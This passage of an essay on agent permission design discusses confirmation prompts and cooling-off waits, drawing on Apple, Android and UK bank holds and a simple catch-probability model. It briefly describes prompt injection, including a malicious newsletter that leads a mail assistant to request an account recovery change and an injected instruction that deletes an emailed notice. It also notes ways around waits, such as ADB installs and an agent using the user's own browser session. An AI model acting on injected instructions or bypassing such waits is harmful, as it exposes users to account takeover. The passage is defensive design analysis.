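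A plan also gives the user a chance to state limits they would not otherwise have thought to mention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with programming agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports this. When they added explicit limits to the original requests and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents proposed an action outside those limits in 384 runs.

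Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, but a real user would have to think of them. A plan that listed the files the agent would delete and their owners could make this easier, because the user could notice a colleague's name and restrict the task before the agent began. The agent and its automatic reviewer would then both have the limit in writing.

Asking less often also makes a longer pause practical. If automatic review cut 100 prompts a day to five, a ten-second pause on each would add at most 50 seconds, the same as half a second on all 100. In Turan's model, referring more actions to a tiring reviewer improves oversight only up to a point, which is another reason to save people's attention. The model also includes an attack that floods the reviewer with requests, which a harness could resist by limiting how many prompts an agent can raise.

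With only five prompts a day, the harness could require users to do more than wait. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues thought that retyping, their slowest design, might suit decisions with severe consequences. For example, the harness could require someone to type a production database's name before deleting it.

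## Cooling-off periods for high-stakes access

Retyping a database's name to confirm a request takes a few seconds, but some requests are rare enough to justify a wait of an hour or a day. Someone might change the recovery phone number on their email account once every few years. Whoever controls that number can often reset the password and lock the owner out, so catching a mistake is worth a day's wait.

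An activation delay only gives people time to see what is on the screen. Even Chrome's three-second wait on full-page warnings ends before most people could ask anyone for advice. During a cooling-off period, people can leave the screen and ask someone. A scammer who was hurrying them may hang up before the period ends, and a message about the request can reach them on another device while they can still cancel.

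### What happens during the wait

Suppose a malicious newsletter leads the mail assistant to request a new recovery phone number at 2 p.m. on Monday. The user takes this for a routine security update and approves it. With a full cooling-off period, the mail provider would handle the change like this:

| Part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The provider stores the new number but does not use it yet |
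| Notice on a second channel | The provider texts the details to the old number |
| Waiting period | The old number stays in force for 24 hours |
| Right to cancel | The user can cancel from their phone at any time |
| Second confirmation | From 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the user can confirm the change on their phone |
| Expiry | The request lapses at 2 p.m. on Wednesday if nobody has confirmed it |

The notice has to go somewhere the agent can't reach. An agent that sorts the user's email might misfile an emailed notice or follow an injected instruction to delete it. The confirmation should take place on a separate device for the same reason.

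Because the provider requires a second confirmation, the change does not take effect if the user never sees the notice. If it took effect automatically, silence would count as consent. The request expires so that the user cannot confirm it weeks later, when they no longer remember where it came from.

### Apple's hour for stolen phones

Some thieves watch a person type their passcode before stealing the phone. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a one-hour wait designed for this situation. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the passcode, the Apple Account password or a recovery contact must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and then pass a second check. The passcode can't be used in place of either check.

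The owner will probably notice that the phone is gone, so Apple doesn't need to send an alert here. They can use the hour to mark it as lost from another device and secure their account. To keep a thief from getting around the wait, Apple blocks changes to these settings on its account website while the protection is on, and requires an hour's wait to turn the protection off away from a familiar place.

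The one-hour delay applies mainly to changes to the account or the phone's security. Using a saved password requires a face or fingerprint scan but no delay, and a passcode is still enough for an Apple Pay purchase. By default, the extra checks don't apply in familiar places, and a delay may end early if the phone arrives at one.

Honest users have to wait as well. The University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that walk-up support staff can't troubleshoot a phone properly during the delay, because even signing out of an account can take an hour. In *Stolen device protection shows an hour security delay even at my home/work*, a thread on Apple's support forum, one person complained of having to start the wait again after missing the end of it by ten minutes. Apple's page doesn't give the number of accounts the delay has saved.

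### Google's day for unverified apps

Google makes Android users wait a day before they can install apps from developers who haven't registered with it. The wait is meant to stop scammers who stay on the phone and coach their victims through switching off security settings. It is part of a new system in which Android checks whether an app's developer has registered. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes the steps. Users turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them and restart the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection the scammer is using. A day later they confirm the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and choose whether to allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

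Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a guide for Android developers, explains that the 24-hour wait is meant to break the urgency and let people check the request independently. The published steps do not include notifying anyone else. If a victim spends the day alone and still believes the scammer, the victim can finish the process when the scammer calls back.

Apps that a company distributes to its own managed devices are exempt, as are apps installed through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that lets developers control a phone from a computer. The ADB exemption is convenient for programmers, but if the phone already trusts a developer's computer, an agent that can run commands on that computer could install an unregistered app without waiting.

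It is too early to know whether the wait reduces scams. The new rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but they cover only apps from participating stores (Keverenge 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*), so people there can still install an unregistered app from a website without waiting. Google will start extending the rules worldwide in January 2027 and will add other sources over several months (Pogorelec 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Registered apps already make up more than 99% of installs, so most people will never encounter the wait.

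### Bank holds on suspicious payments

Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, a UK bank can delay a payment for fraud checks only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived or defrauded the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. It then has until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order to contact the payer or others who may know more. The bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful, and must cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

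The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. It tells banks to release a payment as soon as they are satisfied with it, rather than routinely using all four days. The wait depends on how quickly the bank can get answers, whereas Apple and Google set a fixed time.

Some firms told the FCA that if a bank refuses a payment, a payer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank. The firms wanted to use the delay to persuade the payer not to send it, and the FCA confirmed that the law does not prevent this.

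The value of these scams fell by about 21% after October 2024 compared with 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator. Banks gained the power to hold payments that month, but they also had to start reimbursing eligible victims, which gave them a strong reason to prevent fraud. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to the reimbursement rule and did not evaluate the law on delayed payments, so the fall is little evidence of whether the holds work. Banks reported that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which suggests that a hold without a conversation would achieve less.

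Better evidence comes from the United States, where some states have allowed financial advisers to delay suspicious withdrawals by older clients and contact someone the client trusts. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare places that had them with places that did not yet. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, found drops in both advisers' reports of abuse to the Treasury and financial crimes against older people in FBI data. The effect was stronger for high-value crimes and where older people were isolated.

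Rice Business, the business school at Carlin and Umar's university, suggests that relatives may be less likely to take advantage of a customer if they know an adviser is watching. Customer complaints against advisers did not rise. The study can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the extra person. A summary of state laws for banks on the website of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes a similar combination of holds and trusted contacts. The user of an AI agent could likewise name a relative or colleague to be notified of the most serious requests.

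### How long is long enough?

Suppose a bad request is pending, and the chance that someone notices the problem stays constant at a rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they catch it within *T* hours is:

P = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

This is because the same small fraction of the remaining unnoticed requests gets noticed in each very short interval of the wait. The share still unnoticed therefore decays exponentially, and after *T* hours it is exp(−*rT*).

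If the provider sends a notice that people see after ten hours on average, *r* is 0.1, and if it sends a phone alert that they see after one hour on average, *r* is 1.

| Wait | Chance of catching it, *r* = 0.1 | Chance of catching it, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 98% |
| 24 hours | 91% | Almost 100% |

Because *r* and *T* are multiplied, getting people to notice ten times sooner is as effective as making the wait ten times longer. With the phone alert, a wait of 2 hours and 24 minutes works as well as a full day with the slower notice. Improving the notice is usually better, because it doesn't delay honest requests.

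The rate varies because people sleep. If an agent makes a request at 11 p.m. and the user sleeps until 7 a.m., a one-hour wait ends before they can notice the request. A 24-hour wait contains only 16 waking hours, so at *r* = 0.1 the chance of catching the request falls from 91% to 80%. A provider could avoid much of this problem by counting only daytime hours toward the wait.

The formula fails more seriously when nobody reads the notice or understands what is wrong. If only a share *q* of people would recognise the problem, the chance becomes *q* × (1 − exp(−*rT*)). With *q* at 30% and *r* at 0.1, people catch 27% of bad requests during a one-day wait and 30% during a one-week wait, and a longer wait cannot raise that figure. The person comparing hotels, who found the mailbox request plausible, might be among the 70% who would never recognise the problem.

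Investment scams are an extreme case of late reporting. Frontier Economics cites evidence from a firm that represents victims, which suggests that they may take 18 months on average to report a scam. If victims noticed at a constant rate over that time, only about 0.7% would notice during a four-day hold, before the money left. To raise that share, a bank has to contact the payer and explain its suspicions.

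### Four requests

How long a user should have to wait before approving an agent's request depends mainly on whether they can undo the result and how often they would have to wait. The frequencies below are rough guesses for someone who uses an agent every day.

| Request | Can the user undo it? | How often it comes up | Suggested wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one file | Not if the contents leave the computer, but only one file is exposed | Many times a day | None |
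| Use the webcam once | They can stop the camera but not recall the pictures | A few times a week | Half a second |
| Read a whole mailbox | They can end the access but not recall copied messages | Once per assistant | An hour |
| Change account recovery details | Possibly not, if they are locked out | Every few years | A day |

Reading a file usually shouldn't require a delay or even a prompt. Frequent pauses encourage people to turn prompts off, and the harness can protect most files better by limiting which folders the agent can read and where it can send data. A file full of passwords is an exception and should be protected at least as well as a mailbox.

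Someone who allows the webcam is usually about to join a call, so an hour's wait would make the permission useless. The usual activation delay is enough. If the person has been fooled about who is on the call, they can at least see that the camera is on and turn it off.

A whole mailbox needs more protection because software can copy years of messages in minutes. Mailboxes also receive password reset links, so permission to read one may be enough to take over other accounts. The user normally grants this access once, when setting up the assistant, and an hour's delay is tolerable if they can try the assistant in the meantime on messages they select. The delay is worth imposing only with a fast notice, since at *r* = 0.1 it would catch only one bad request in ten.

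A one-day wait is reasonable for changes to recovery details because a mistaken change could leave the owner unable to correct it. The old details should keep working during the wait so that the owner can still cancel the change.

The right wait depends on the type of request. If a share *p* of requests is bad, each bad one costs *L*, and a wait catches a share *P* of them, the wait saves an average of *p* × *L* × *P* per request. Suppose one recovery change in 1,000 is fraudulent and costs the owner $5,000. A day's wait that catches 91% of these saves $4.55 per request, which may well justify the delay, since recovery changes are rarely urgent. Now suppose one file request in 10,000 is harmful and costs $50. An hour's wait that catches 10% of these saves a twentieth of a cent per request and stops the agent's work for an hour each time. These figures are invented, but the gap is so large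 that even big errors in them would not justify making people wait for every file.

### Urgent work and overnight tasks

Some legitimate requests can't wait. A traveller who has lost their phone may need to change their recovery number immediately, but to the provider this looks much like an attempt to steal the account. An emergency button to skip the wait would not solve the problem, because a scammer would tell the victim to press it.

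Apple and UK banks can end a wait early, but they require evidence first. Apple requires the phone to arrive at a familiar place, and banks rely on information from the payer or the police. A mail provider could similarly let a trusted contact, named well in advance, approve an urgent change. The agent's own statement that the matter is urgent should not count as evidence, since it may have come from an injected instruction.

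Overnight tasks are harder to fit around a wait. Suppose an agent starts work at 11 p.m. and requests access to a mailbox at 1 a.m. The one-hour wait ends at 2 a.m., but the user isn't awake to confirm until 7 a.m., so the agent waits six hours. The provider could let access begin automatically at 2 a.m., but then the wait would not protect the user, who slept through it. The agent can instead work on other parts of the task until morning, if there are any.

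Before going to bed, the user could also grant everything the agent might need. This avoids the overnight delay, but the user has to guess what the agent will need and is likely to grant too much. A long wait for each new permission therefore encourages people to give agents broad access early and leave it in place.

One weakness of Google's design for Android is that people wait one day whether they want to allow unregistered apps for a week or forever, so anyone who expects to install another app later has a good reason to choose forever. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that people who switch the permission off have ten minutes to switch it back on before they have to wait another day. The permission can also carry over to a new phone (Android Authority, 2026).

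In a poll of the site's readers, 79% of more than 7,300 respondents thought the rules harmed Android's openness or went too far. The respondents were enthusiasts who chose to take part, but they are also the people most likely to install unregistered apps.

The wait before an agent gains access could be shorter for narrower requests. For example, access to one mail folder for a week might require a ten-minute wait, while permanent access to the whole mailbox might require a day. The user could renew the narrow permission without waiting again, as long as the agent asked for nothing more. Users would then be less tempted to grant everything at the start.

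Users can also avoid the wait by logging in to their mail in a browser that the agent controls. The agent can then read every message through the user's own session, and the provider receives no new access request to delay. If providers leave this route open, a wait on the official connection will mostly slow down people who try to set up their agents carefully.
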